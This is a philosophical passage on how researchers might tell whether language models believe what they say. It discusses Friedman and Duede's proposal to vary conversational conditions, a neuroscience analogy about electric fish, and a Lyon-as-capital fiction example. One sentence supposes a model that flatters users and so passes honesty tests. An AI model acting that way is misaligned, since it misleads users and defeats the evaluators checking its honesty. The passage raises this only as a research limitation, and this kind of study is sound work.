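Friedman and Duede compare the study of language models to neuroscience, where researchers have argued that you have to know what an animal does before you can understand its brain. Some fish find objects by producing a weak electric field. Researchers first studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that prey produces much narrower signals, and that broad signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

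Friedman and Duede propose studying language models by systematically varying the circumstances of a conversation. Researchers can change a model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Friedman and Duede think this could answer many practical questions about how far to trust models without settling whether models have beliefs. They do not reject research on internal states, but want studies of behaviour to guide it.

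This proposal addresses the problem of acceptance better than probes alone do, but a model's behaviour under varied conditions can still fit more than one interpretation. A model that always gave answers its users liked might pass many honesty tests because the testers liked honest answers. Internal measures could then provide evidence that the outputs do not, especially if researchers test those measures in the same range of situations.

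Suppose a user asks a model to help with a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France. The model puts the president's office in Lyon and represents this internally as correct. The user then asks for help with a real appointment at a French ministry, and the model gives directions to Paris. The change suggests that the model accepted the claim about Lyon for the story but did not believe it. Even if the model's internal states about Lyon and Paris both had recombinable parts for the city, France and being a capital, those parts would not show which state was the belief.
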